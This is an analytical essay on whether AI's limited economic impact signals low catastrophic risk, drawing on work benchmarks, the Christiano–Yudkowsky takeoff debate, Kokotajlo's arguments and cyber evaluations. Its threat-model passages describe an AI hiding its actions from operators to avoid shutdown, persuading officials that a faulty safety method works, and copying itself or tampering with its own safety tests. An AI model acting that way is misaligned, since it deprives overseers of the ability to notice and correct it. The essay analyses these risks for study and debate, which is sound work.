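Suppose a product takes one hour to design and one hour to assemble. If AI makes design ten times faster, each product takes 1.1 hours instead of 2, so the same working hours produce about 1.82 times as many products. Even if AI made design instant, output would only double, because every product would still take an hour to assemble.

Even the rise to 1.82 assumes that the designer can spend most of the day on assembly. If the designer stays at the desk, the other worker still assembles one product an hour and output does not rise. Weak links and slow adoption therefore make each other worse, because speeding up one step raises output only to the extent that the firm moves people to the steps that are still slow.

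If work consists of many equally long steps and AI makes a share s of them instant, output rises to 1/(1 − s) times its original level, because the remaining steps take as long as before. Automating half of the steps doubles output, automating 90% multiplies it by ten, and automating 99% multiplies it by a hundred. AI could therefore become extremely good at half of all work while the economy only doubled in size, and that doubling would take years if firms were slow to reorganise. The formula assumes a fixed mix of steps, so gains are larger if people can replace the slow step with more of the fast one, for example by using a detailed computer simulation in place of some laboratory experiments.

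The Gradient's 2023 essay *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* relies on this idea. Its example is an economy that produces only opinion articles and buildings. AI that writes a hundred times faster might only double the size of this economy (the formula above gives 1.98), because articles cannot substitute for buildings. The economist William Baumol described the general pattern in the 1960s. As technology makes some goods cheap, the goods and services it does not improve take up a growing share of spending and slow overall growth. Televisions and food have become cheaper relative to wages, while health care and education have remained expensive because they still need so much labour.

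Research has weak links too. The Gradient gives the example of a scientist who must both summarise papers and pipette fluids. Even if an AI could summarise every paper, new results would still depend on someone doing the pipetting. The essay uses work by the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones to argue that automating most of the steps in producing ideas has a very different effect from automating all of them.

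According to the essay, several of the hardest tasks in the wider economy are in housing, energy, transport and health care, which together make up more than a third of US GDP and all involve heavy regulation and complicated physical work. Politics can also delay automation after engineers have solved the technical problem. For example, London Underground drivers earn nearly twice the national median, although the technology to replace them at least partly has existed for decades.

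The Gradient's technical forecasts have proved less accurate. It cited analysts who thought that another tenfold increase in computing for AI was impractical because it would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but American companies now spend that much on data centres every year. But its argument about weak links does not depend on those forecasts, because a house still needs someone or something to build it, however good AI becomes at writing and mathematics.

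Robots could do some of that work, but most now cost too much. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, although mostly in limited settings. Robots are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of job tasks. If prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. Mass production or better design might speed this up, so the 40 years is more an extrapolation than a forecast. Price is a third possible explanation for AI's small impact, alongside slow adoption and missing abilities, because a firm that can buy a suitable robot and knows how to use it will still hire a person if the person is cheaper.

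### Tests that resemble paid work

Exam results show little about which tasks AI can do for an employer. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which language models are good at recalling. Preparing a legal filing takes strategy and judgement, and two good lawyers may disagree about the best approach, so a filing is much harder to mark than an exam. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 40% of effort on AI benchmarks goes into topics such as mathematics and coding, although the related occupations account for only 3.5% of American jobs. Several groups have therefore built tests from the kinds of work people are paid to do.

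OpenAI's test, GDPval, has 1,320 tasks, mostly knowledge work, from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy. People wrote the tasks and judge the results by comparing an AI's work with an expert's. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the first results, from 2025, AI won more than half of its comparisons with experts in certain occupations. By mid-2026 the leading models had reached about 85%, according to *After Automation*, an essay on AI and work. The essay also suggests that they had started from very low scores, which does not fit the 2025 results, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

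*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported very different results. It tested AIs on 240 complete projects in fields including architecture, video animation, game development, product design and data analysis. Most of the projects came from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and some had taken more than 100 hours. Each AI received the client's brief and the necessary files. Three people then compared its work with the freelancer's and decided, by majority vote, whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The evaluators agreed with one another about 94% of the time.

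In October 2025 the best system, an agent called Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 on 1.7%. Manus earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or about 1.2%, so its successes were mostly on cheaper projects. Nearly 18% of the AI submissions contained corrupted files and 36% were incomplete. One video was eight seconds long although the client had asked for eight minutes, and in some architectural projects the house looked different from one view to the next. Many failures happened because the systems could not check their finished work and correct it, especially when checking meant looking at something or trying it out.

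The best score rose about sixfold over the next nine months. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results of 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5. The newsletter Import AI (2026), which dates the update to July 2026, puts Fable 5 at 16.1%, a difference of about one project. Some of the gain may have come from better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task, rather than from the models themselves, though an employer would benefit either way. The July results predate OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, released in September, which the company describes as the best model for professional work and computer use.

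### Why the scores differ so much

A model can do well on GDPval and badly on the Remote Labor Index because the tests cover different work. Many GDPval tasks involve writing, searching the web or routine administration, which suit a language model. The Remote Labor Index contains far more work with images, sound, video and 3D models. Even in 2025, AI sometimes matched the freelancers at writing reports, making logos and coding simple interactive charts, so the low average on the Remote Labor Index partly reflects its mix of projects.

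The projects are also longer, and a single serious fault can make one fail. An architect's client will reject an otherwise excellent set of drawings if the floor plan does not match the sketch. The AI would then score zero on that project, even if a person could fix the floor plan in half an hour and so save most of a day. The index measures how often AI can replace a freelancer on a whole project, so AI could score low and still save a lot of time for a freelancer who uses it as an assistant.

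Neither test covers a whole job, which usually includes finding out what needs doing. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involved talking to the client or working in a team, which probably makes AI look better than it would in ordinary employment. They also left out back-end programming because their evaluation system could not easily handle it, which probably makes AI look worse, since programming is one of its strengths. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both tests for the research group Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect higher scores to go with greater usefulness, but consider the tasks too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can take over a profession.

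Two newer projects use AI both to write the tests and to mark them. Wan and colleagues produced EconEvals, which covers far more of the economy than GDPval because it can generate questions for all 1,016 occupations in the US government's database of work. Its questions cost less than $1,000 to produce, compared with an estimated $500,000 or more for GDPval's, though they accept that GDPval's are of higher quality. They also simulated workers using a chatbot, step by step, and estimated that in 47% of occupations it could save substantial time on at least half of the tasks.

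Somerstep and colleagues tested how well an AI agent does office work that requires using other software, such as looking up a record and then acting on it. They gave Kimi-k2.5, a Chinese model, nearly 5,000 scenarios from nine occupations. Kimi usually followed the right general procedure, scoring an average of 4.08 out of 5, but it made only about 60% of the required calls to other software correctly. When a simulated colleague helped, Kimi finished more of the work, but its individual calls were less accurate. Kimi also wrote the scenarios and played the parts of the software and the colleague, so flaws in the test may have caused some of the errors. Still, the pattern resembles the failures on the Remote Labor Index, where AI often produced roughly the right kind of work but with faults that made it unusable.

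### Evidence that separates the explanations

The most informative cases are those in which only one of the two obstacles, slow adoption or missing abilities, is present. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on freelance projects with nearly all the obstacles to adoption removed. No manager has to be persuaded, no law prevents the work, and the brief and files contain everything the freelancer needed. In July the best model still failed on about five projects out of six, and slow adoption by firms cannot explain those failures. Missing abilities were therefore a real obstacle to AI doing this kind of work alone, at least until the middle of this year.

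Other evidence shows that people don't use AI for some tasks where it would probably help. Wan and colleagues found that use of Anthropic's Claude was low for 79% of the tasks on which they predicted large time savings. Apart from limits such as the inability to do physical work, the main obstacles they identified were that the chatbot could not see confidential data or operate a firm's internal software. A more intelligent chatbot would face the same restrictions. The 79% probably overstates the untapped potential, since some of those workers may use a different AI and the time savings come from simulations. Somerstep and colleagues also found that AI could do more than people were using it for, but their usage data includes conversations with models as old as GPT-3.5, so part of that gap may reflect the age of the data.

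The neglect of "thinking" models is a cleaner example of slow adoption, since people who already had ChatGPT open did not switch to a better mode. Bick and colleagues also found uneven use within occupations, even though those workers had much the same models available. A lack of AI abilities cannot easily explain either result.

AI companies face the fewest barriers to adopting AI. Their employees know the tools well, their managers want them to use AI, and most of their work is already on computers. AI already writes a large share of their code. This supports Patel's claim that capable AI can spread quickly, and it means that figures for the whole economy understate what the best systems can do. But programming suits AI unusually well because running code shows immediately whether it works, so a law firm with equally enthusiastic staff might gain much less.

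Comparing old and new firms in the same industry would help to settle how much of the delay comes from reorganisation. A firm founded this year can build its work around AI from the start, just as a new factory in the 1920s could be designed for electric motors. Such firms should soon take business from established rivals that use the same models if old habits are the main obstacle, but they will run into the same AI failures if the main obstacle is a lack of abilities. The online freelance market offers another test, because clients there can switch from a person to an AI without reorganising anything. If the rise in Remote Labor Index scores has little effect on freelancers' work over the next year or two, a lack of abilities will seem to explain less of the delay.

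The two explanations partly overlap, because unreliability is a missing ability that slows adoption. A firm that has to check everything an AI produces has good reason to adopt it slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe a "capability-reliability gap", in which AI can do a task in a demonstration but not dependably enough for daily use. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because their makers could not safely let them learn by crashing, whereas the game-playing program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), a newer paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and others recommends measuring reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind. *AI's Reliability Gap*, a 2026 essay, likewise considers unreliability alongside the difficulty of redesigning work.

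Premise 2 is therefore partly right. AI's small impact does show that it cannot yet do most whole jobs without help, and the tests confirm this more directly than the productivity statistics do. The rest of the shortfall comes from firms and people not making full use of what AI can already do, and nobody has measured how large that part is. The missing abilities also don't limit how good AI can be at other things. An AI that cannot keep a house looking the same from one drawing to the next may still be extremely good at chemistry or at breaking into computers.

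## Can catastrophe come before large economic change?

These uneven abilities count against premise 3, which holds that AI needs at least as much capability to cause a catastrophe as to transform the economy. But the best-known argument for the premise comes from a researcher who takes catastrophic risk seriously.

### Christiano's case for growth first

In 2018 Paul Christiano, who works on making AI pursue the aims people intend, published an essay about *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming capability. He argued that weaker AI would transform the economy before overwhelming AI existed. People can usually build a slightly worse version of a machine before the machine itself. A slightly worse version of an AI that could take over the world would still be enormously useful, so companies would build and sell it.

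Christiano also proposed counting a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of the debate that followed, puts the current doubling time at about 25 years, so even a "slow" takeoff would make the economy grow nearly seven times as fast as it does now.

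History mostly follows the pattern Christiano expects. The research group AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled without first doubling more slowly, over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a probable one between 10,000 and 4000 BC. The Industrial Revolution was not an exception, because growth had sped up gradually before it. The prehistoric figures are very rough, though, and AI might take over the work of improving itself, which no earlier technology could do.

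Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about a one-third chance. After the debate, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave his ordering a 69% chance, about four points lower than before.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about extinction from AI since the 2000s, answered the essay at length in September 2021 and then debated it with its author, Christiano. They agreed on very little. Yudkowsky thought the most likely future was one where "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds".

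He thought that regulation and slow-moving institutions would keep most of AI's benefits out of the growth figures. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that does it in an hour changes little while approval takes years. A company with world-ending AI might use the same technology to build a true self-driving car, but an AI can attack people without waiting for approval, so the world could end a few years before regulators approved the car.

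Yudkowsky also denied that slightly weaker systems would do slightly less harm. Suppose an AI can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators. If it expects them to shut it down once they notice the other 5%, it has good reason to do nothing suspicious. A slightly more capable version that can hide everything can act without being noticed, so the operators see no minor attack before the major one.

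His other comparison was with a nuclear reactor. The reaction dies out if each neutron produces an average of 0.999 new ones, and grows without limit if it produces 1.001. After 10,000 rounds, the number of neutrons has shrunk about 22,000-fold in the first case and grown about 22,000-fold in the second. Yudkowsky expected AI that improves AI to have a similar threshold. He also pointed out that human brains differ only modestly from those of chimpanzees, yet only humans have built spacecraft. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas developers deliberately make AI as useful as they can. That answer seems right, and it considerably weakens the chimpanzee comparison.

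The point about regulation matters most for premise 3, because it holds even if AI improves smoothly. It also fits the evidence that firms and professions adopt AI slowly. But regulation probably cannot keep growth flat everywhere. Christiano listed factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment as things AI could improve, and he doubted that every country would refuse to build them. Regulation could well delay the economic signal by years and make it smaller without removing it.

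### What each of them expected to see

Christiano expected AI to become gradually more valuable in many industries. Coding assistants would start out poor and steadily improve, investment would eventually reach trillions of dollars, and companies would bid up the prices of chips and other inputs. At some point AI would double the speed of AI research, and later doublings would come faster. Yudkowsky expected jumps in income only in lightly regulated fields. He thought the dangerous system might be an odd prototype outside the main flow of investment, as the Wright brothers' aircraft was.

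Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find anything to bet on, because steady progress that ends in sudden catastrophe looks the same, until the catastrophe, as steady progress that continues. Three months later they agreed to bet on whether AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad before 2025, which Yudkowsky thought slightly more likely than Christiano did. The result of such a bet is little evidence about whether growth or catastrophe comes first.

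Investment since then has fit Christiano's view better than Yudkowsky's. Spending on data centres has soared, memory chips have become more expensive, and coding assistants have improved more or less continuously. Yudkowsky had said that investment and revenue in the trillions sounded nearly impossible on his model. But the effect on productivity has been tiny, as Yudkowsky predicted. That also fits Christiano's view if the large effects are still a few years away.

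One supporter of the gradual view later tried to use AI revenue to test it against the sudden-takeoff view. Suppose believers in a sudden takeoff think AI's annual revenue beforehand could be anything from $10 million to $10 trillion, with each of the six tenfold steps equally likely. Reaching $1 billion without a takeoff would then rule out a third of the possibilities, and reaching $100 billion would rule out two-thirds. A critic replied that a sudden takeoff implies nothing about the revenue of ordinary AI, just as the conservation of energy implies nothing about how quickly tritium decays. Even if that is true, rising revenue favors a theory that predicted it over one that fits any level of revenue.

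Even if Christiano is completely right, his view offers defenders of premise 3 less reassurance than they might expect. He thought it very likely that the world economy would grow by 10% in a single year before any AI catastrophe, but added that this sign "might be too late to be helpful".

### Different abilities, different delays

Daniel Kokotajlo challenged the link between growth and danger in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). He argued that forecasters should care about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce AI risk. That point could come when a dangerous system is deployed, when its training ends, or years earlier if weaker AI has already sent events badly off course.

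Faster growth and the point of no return would both be effects of AI's abilities. They may need different abilities, and each takes its own time to follow once the abilities exist. Let A be the date when AI gains the necessary abilities and D the delay before the effect appears, with subscripts g for growth and p for the point of no return. The point of no return comes first if

A_p + D_p < A_g + D_g.

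Suppose AI becomes able to transform the economy in 2030, but firms take ten years to make full use of it, so growth takes off in 2040. Suppose also that AI able to seize political control arrives in 2035 and needs two years to succeed. People would then lose control in 2037, three years before growth takes off, even though the dangerous abilities arrived five years after the useful ones.

Premise 3 is true in this example, because the catastrophe requires more capability than the transformation does. The argument from limited impact still fails, because an observer in 2036 would see modest growth and wrongly conclude that AI was far from dangerous. Premise 3 is therefore reassuring only if AI's abilities affect the economy fairly quickly, and the evidence on adoption suggests that they often do not.

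Kokotajlo thought there was a good chance that the point of no return would come years before economic growth picked up, but accepted that it might come years after. He placed the burden of proof on anyone who expects the two to arrive together. That is fair, though his claim is easier to defend because it concerns the point of no return and not the disaster itself. People lose the power to prevent a disaster before it happens, so growth could speed up after the point of no return but before the disaster, too late to serve as a warning.

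### How control could be lost first

Kokotajlo most fully develops the possibility that AI could bring political or military power before it transforms the economy. To speed up the world economy, AI would have to design new products, get factories built and compete with established firms. Winning a war or a political struggle can be quicker. For example, Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in about two years.

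An AI might not have to fight. If its developers had used a faulty safety method, it could help persuade officials that the method worked, when many respected people already believed it did. A company or government that dismissed AI risk could also use an AI that had no aims of its own to win the same argument. But winning that argument would not itself kill anyone. It would make the point of no return come sooner only if a much more capable system followed, and that system may well need all the ability that premise 3 requires.

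AI could also become dangerous before it changes the economy much, because new abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. Kokotajlo imagines a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. Almost no employer would use it to replace an office worker, but a government might pay a million dollars a day for a brilliant political or military strategist. This period might be short, since the price of a given level of AI ability tends to fall as chips and methods improve.

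In a cold war between great powers, governments might keep much of the world's best AI research to themselves, so the economy would grow more slowly than AI's abilities allowed. Even without secrecy, the economy could lag behind if each generation of research tools helps to produce the next within months. A dangerous system could then arrive while firms are still installing products from several generations earlier.

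AI could also damage public reasoning. If persuasive AI made it much harder for people to agree on basic facts, governments might lose the ability to handle AI safely, even if the AI was not especially powerful. A great many people would have to use or encounter persuasive AI for this to happen, but it would not require much economic growth. Social media, for example, became a large part of political life without noticeably speeding up the world economy.

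Finally, destroying things may be easier than producing them. Kokotajlo wrote that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe while none could speed up world growth. "Dozens" seems too high, since only nine states have nuclear weapons and most of their arsenals probably could not end humanity. But causing a catastrophe short of extinction is still easier than speeding up world growth. Nuclear states have had this power for decades without using it, so having the power does not by itself make catastrophe likely. AI would raise the danger mainly by giving that power to many more people, or by having destructive aims itself.

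Kokotajlo also argued against using economic growth as a guide to how close AI risk is. If all the important skills arrive together, AI will go quickly from useless to overwhelming, with no earlier rise in growth as a warning. If they arrive separately, the dangerous ones may come before the profitable ones. But this argument leaves out Christiano's view that the skills will improve together over a number of years, in which case growth would be a reasonable guide.

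### The European conquests

Kokotajlo cited European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. But world economic growth did not pick up strongly until about 1850. He concluded that much of the world had passed its own point of no return before the economic transformation began.

He warned against relying heavily on this analogy. Other cases might fit AI better, and it is unclear what would count as a failure of alignment in this one. One could even argue that the internet corresponds to the sailing ships and AI to the steam engine, which came later.

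A critic argued in the discussion after the essay that growth was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population had grown by about 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500 and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Even 0.14% was fast for such a long period. If the world's population had grown at that rate from 5000 BC to AD 1000, it would have increased about 4,000-fold, whereas typical estimates are closer to 50-fold. Kokotajlo accepted that the history supported his argument less than he had thought.

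He also agreed that growth in the most advanced countries is a better guide than world growth, because any acceleration should appear there first. There were some warning signs in the conquerors' own economies that were not visible in the world average. Today that would mean watching AI companies and the countries where they operate rather than the world economy. The analogy still shows that a modest advantage can bring great power before it brings great wealth, though epidemics that killed much of the population of the Americas also helped the conquerors a great deal.

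### More ways to be useful than to be dangerous

Kokotajlo considered the objection that world output is at least easy to measure. He replied that a vague measure of the right thing is better than a precise measure of the wrong one. He agreed that the value of AI companies would be a significantly better measure. On that measure AI's impact already looks large, given how much investors have bid up companies tied to the data-centre boom. Anyone who relies on premise 3 should explain why they give more weight to flat productivity than to soaring share prices, though they could fairly answer that investors are often wrong.

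The most serious objection was that there are many more ways for AI to be useful than to cause a catastrophe, so some useful ones should come first. Kokotajlo replied that AI would have to automate an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30%, before growth sped up, and that by then it might well be able to do every task needed for at least one route to the point of no return.

This reply is much stronger for dangers that need a few special skills than for a takeover that needs many. Suppose AI has automated a random 30% of all tasks. If a catastrophe needs only one particular task, there is a 30% chance that AI can do it, but if it needs five unrelated tasks, the chance that AI can do all of them is 0.3⁵, or about one in 400. In reality, AI has improved fastest at tasks done on a computer, which include writing software, finding security flaws, persuading people and summarising research.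 The chance that AI can do a dangerous combination of these tasks is therefore much higher than one in 400.

### Which risks need wide adoption?

Premise 3 is easier to judge if one asks how widely people must adopt AI before each kind of catastrophe becomes possible.

| Kind of catastrophe | Adoption it needs | Would large economic change come first? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | Most jobs, much of culture and government | Almost certainly |
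| Collapse of services that depend on AI | Power, finance, transport or food supply | Probably |
| Breakdown of public reasoning | Large numbers of ordinary users | Not necessarily |
| Engineered pathogen | One group with access | No |
| Cyberattack on essential services | One group with access | No |
| Loss of control inside a laboratory | One AI company | No, but heavy investment probably would |

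Gradual disempowerment fits premise 3 best. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people fairly well partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. For over a century, about 60% of American GDP has gone to pay for labour. If AI took over most of this work, governments could fund themselves by taxing AI profits, much as some oil states depend little on taxing their citizens. People could gradually lose influence over their societies even if no AI ever tried to seize power.

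This cannot happen while AI does only a small part of the work. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces the same path from capability to widespread use, then to job losses, and finally to people being unable to afford basic necessities. Economic statistics are a sensible warning system here, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the shares of GDP that go to labour and to AI. The narrow effects on employment so far indicate that the process has hardly begun.

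Even so, people might welcome the early signs. Kulveit and colleagues expect that disempowerment could come with fast growth and rising incomes, while people make a smaller share of economic decisions. They also think that firms and individuals may stop investing in human skills before AI can replace them, and the fall in computer science enrolment may be an early example. Parts of the process could also happen before the wider economy changes much. A government could automate its police and army while most offices and factories still employed people, and it would then no longer have to worry that its officers might refuse an order.

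Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that such accounts leave out opposition. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse, such as companies using their profits to weaken regulation, but not the protests, political movements and social conflict that might slow it down. They discuss resistance, but expect competition to push aside whoever resists. Jedlička's criticism is a reason to think a smooth loss of human power is less likely, especially in democracies where most voters would be losing their jobs.

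But conflict can itself be dangerous. Jedlička compares people's response to AI with a bank run, in which customers who expect a collapse cause one by withdrawing their money. The expectation of powerful AI might cause more disruption than AI itself. If one state attacked another because it feared losing the race to build advanced AI, the war could be catastrophic even if the AI never worked, a possibility Premise 3 does not cover.

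Economic dependence, like gradual disempowerment, requires wide adoption. If banks, hospitals and electricity grids relied on AI that nobody could quickly replace, one shared fault could cause enormous harm. The same fault would do much less harm while those services could still run without AI. Jedlička describes a related scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption build up until society is too fragile to absorb another shock.

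Misuse needs far less adoption than large economic change does. A small group that used AI to design a pathogen or attack a water system would not need law firms or other businesses to have adopted it. Loss of control inside an AI company would require only its own staff to use the system. Yudkowsky thought that the dangerous AI would probably be a research prototype, because prototypes are often far ahead of anything a company can sell.

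A laboratory like that would still show up in economic data as spending on chips and buildings, even if productivity stayed flat, because training and running the best models requires expensive data centres. The data-centre boom is therefore more relevant to this danger than AI's small effect on ordinary firms.

### The best defence of premise 3

Defenders of premise 3 can argue that a catastrophe also takes long, reliable work in the real world, which AI does badly. If a single mistake ruins a plan, an AI that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 200-step plan only about 13% of the time. To seize power, an AI would need to follow a plan for months, notice its own mistakes, learn from unfamiliar situations and get things done outside the computer. An AI with those abilities could also do most jobs.

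A takeover might even be harder than ordinary work, because its victims would resist, whereas employers help their workers and correct their errors. An AI caught plotting might also never get another chance, while an office AI that makes an obvious mistake can redo the task. Companies also have strong reasons to find and sell every useful ability as early as possible. Christiano similarly told Yudkowsky that a system that ended the world would be preceded by others able to do practically the same things.

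This defence largely succeeds for an AI that tries to take over the world against alert opponents and without human help. Such an AI would probably need most of the abilities that could transform the economy, and perhaps some that are even harder to acquire. It would also depend on people or robots for power and chips. But the defence doesn't show that firms would already be using those abilities, so there might still be little economic warning.

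The defence is much weaker when people supply what the AI lacks. A business gains little from AI if someone has to check every line of its work, because checking takes nearly as long as doing the job. But a terrorist group may be willing to spend thousands of hours checking the AI's work to succeed once. Its members can carry out the physical steps and correct many of the AI's mistakes. The AI then only has to provide the expertise they don't have, such as how to fix a failed laboratory procedure.

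Unreliability also matters less to attackers who can try again. An employee who succeeded at 1% of tasks would be useless, but 300 independent attacks with a 1% chance each have about a 95% chance of at least one success. Many cyberattacks are cheap enough to repeat this way, although defenders can learn from failed attempts and fix the flaw that the attacks exploit. Growing a pathogen is slower and more likely to attract attention, so unreliability remains a bigger obstacle there.

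Weak links limit how much a producer can make, so AI that is excellent at finding security flaws but mediocre at everything else might add almost nothing to national output. It might still be able to shut down a large part of that output, because an attacker can look for the one step that is easiest to break.

Loss of control inside a laboratory falls between these cases. The early stages, such as an AI copying itself or tampering with its own safety tests, would be mostly software work, which AI is already good at. Going from there to lasting control over people would take many of the abilities that the defence describes. Staff who noticed in time could still switch the system off, so the danger depends on how well an AI can hide what it is doing as well as on how much useful work it can do. Only direct tests of the systems can measure how well they hide their actions, because productivity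 figures don't cover it.

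## How dangerous are the systems that exist now?

Test results for today's AI systems look much more alarming than the record of actual harm. Tests measure what a system can do, often with its safeguards switched off. Harm also depends on whether anyone wants to use that ability and how well the targets defend themselves. Estimates of catastrophic risk are less certain than the test results or the record of harm, because AI has not yet caused a catastrophe to study. The test results bear most directly on Premise 3, which is about how much ability a catastrophe needs.

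### Breaking into a company network

The strongest evidence of a dangerous ability comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body that tests how far AI models can get in attacking simulated computer networks. In April, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second to complete one of the institute's full simulated attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI then built harder networks, and in December its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two newer OpenAI models had beaten the hardest of them.

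That network, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Zero Energy followed many of the practices that security experts recommend and, unlike the institute's earlier networks, had no weak route planted for the models to find.

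| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Nobody helped the models during these runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do in its networks before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected Zero Energy to remain unbeaten for much longer.

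The model succeeded in all twelve runs, which is a small sample but does indicate reliability. A model with a 78% success rate would have only about a 5% chance of doing this, so the true rate on this network is probably higher. This weakens the best defence of premise 3, which relied on AI being bad at long tasks where mistakes build up. The runs lasted for hours and must have involved many mistakes, but a failed attempt on a computer usually produces an error message, and the model can try something else. Laboratories and political campaigns give much slower and vaguer feedback, so the result is only weak evidence of how reliable AI would be there.

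The conditions were also easier than in a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company might have noticed the intrusion and cut it off. AISI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the test does not show that a member of the public could get the same result. The abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) repeats this warning.

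Safeguards may not protect people for long, though, because anyone who can download a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) can usually remove its safeguards. In its 2025 tests, AISI found that downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models on cyber tasks, and it has since measured a smaller gap. It cautioned that downloadable models might not match the recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If downloadable models do keep pace, criminals could have something like GPT-6.2 Astra, without safeguards, before the end of 2027.

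*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by another evaluator, Irregular, also reports large gains. In its test, models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier, "Elite". The difficulty labels are at best a rough guide, since both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones.

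AISI also estimates the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete, measured by the time an expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. That change raises the estimated growth from a factor of about 2.8 a year to almost six. Newer models have since exceeded even the faster trend.

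### Cyberattacks outside the laboratory

The record of real attacks is less dramatic. By mid-November 2026, researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. But the share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, as the French technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026).

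Even if attackers exploit a steady 1.4% of vulnerabilities, the number they exploit rises with the total. That share of 100,000 vulnerabilities would be about 1,400, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025, when the total was below 50,000. The number of exploited flaws may therefore have doubled, and it could rise further as attackers get to recently published flaws. The figures don't show how much damage each attack did or whether the attackers used AI.

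Much of the surge is probably good news, because software makers are using AI to find their own flaws. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026). But repairs can lag far behind discovery. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) reports that VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Until the maintainers fix a flaw, anyone else whose AI finds it could exploit it.

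Even a successful attack on a company network falls far short of causing mass death. To cause a catastrophe, attackers would probably have to disable many essential services at once and keep them down while engineers tried to restore them. OpenAI still puts both Astra models in its highest category of cyber danger, "Critical", and AISI thinks its results support that rating. Anthropic's August risk report does not treat cyberattacks as one of its main catastrophic threats. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, suggests this is because a cyberattack might not be catastrophic enough by itself, but he still finds the omission odd. OpenAI and Anthropic could both be right if AI can now break into well-defended networks but nobody knows how much lasting damage a large campaign of such attacks would do.

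### Biological weapons

Biology has better experiments than cyber on whether AI helps non-experts, but its laboratory evidence is older. The largest trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in the summer of 2025 and randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work either with the help of language models or with only the internet. Together, their tasks resembled part of the work of producing a virus.

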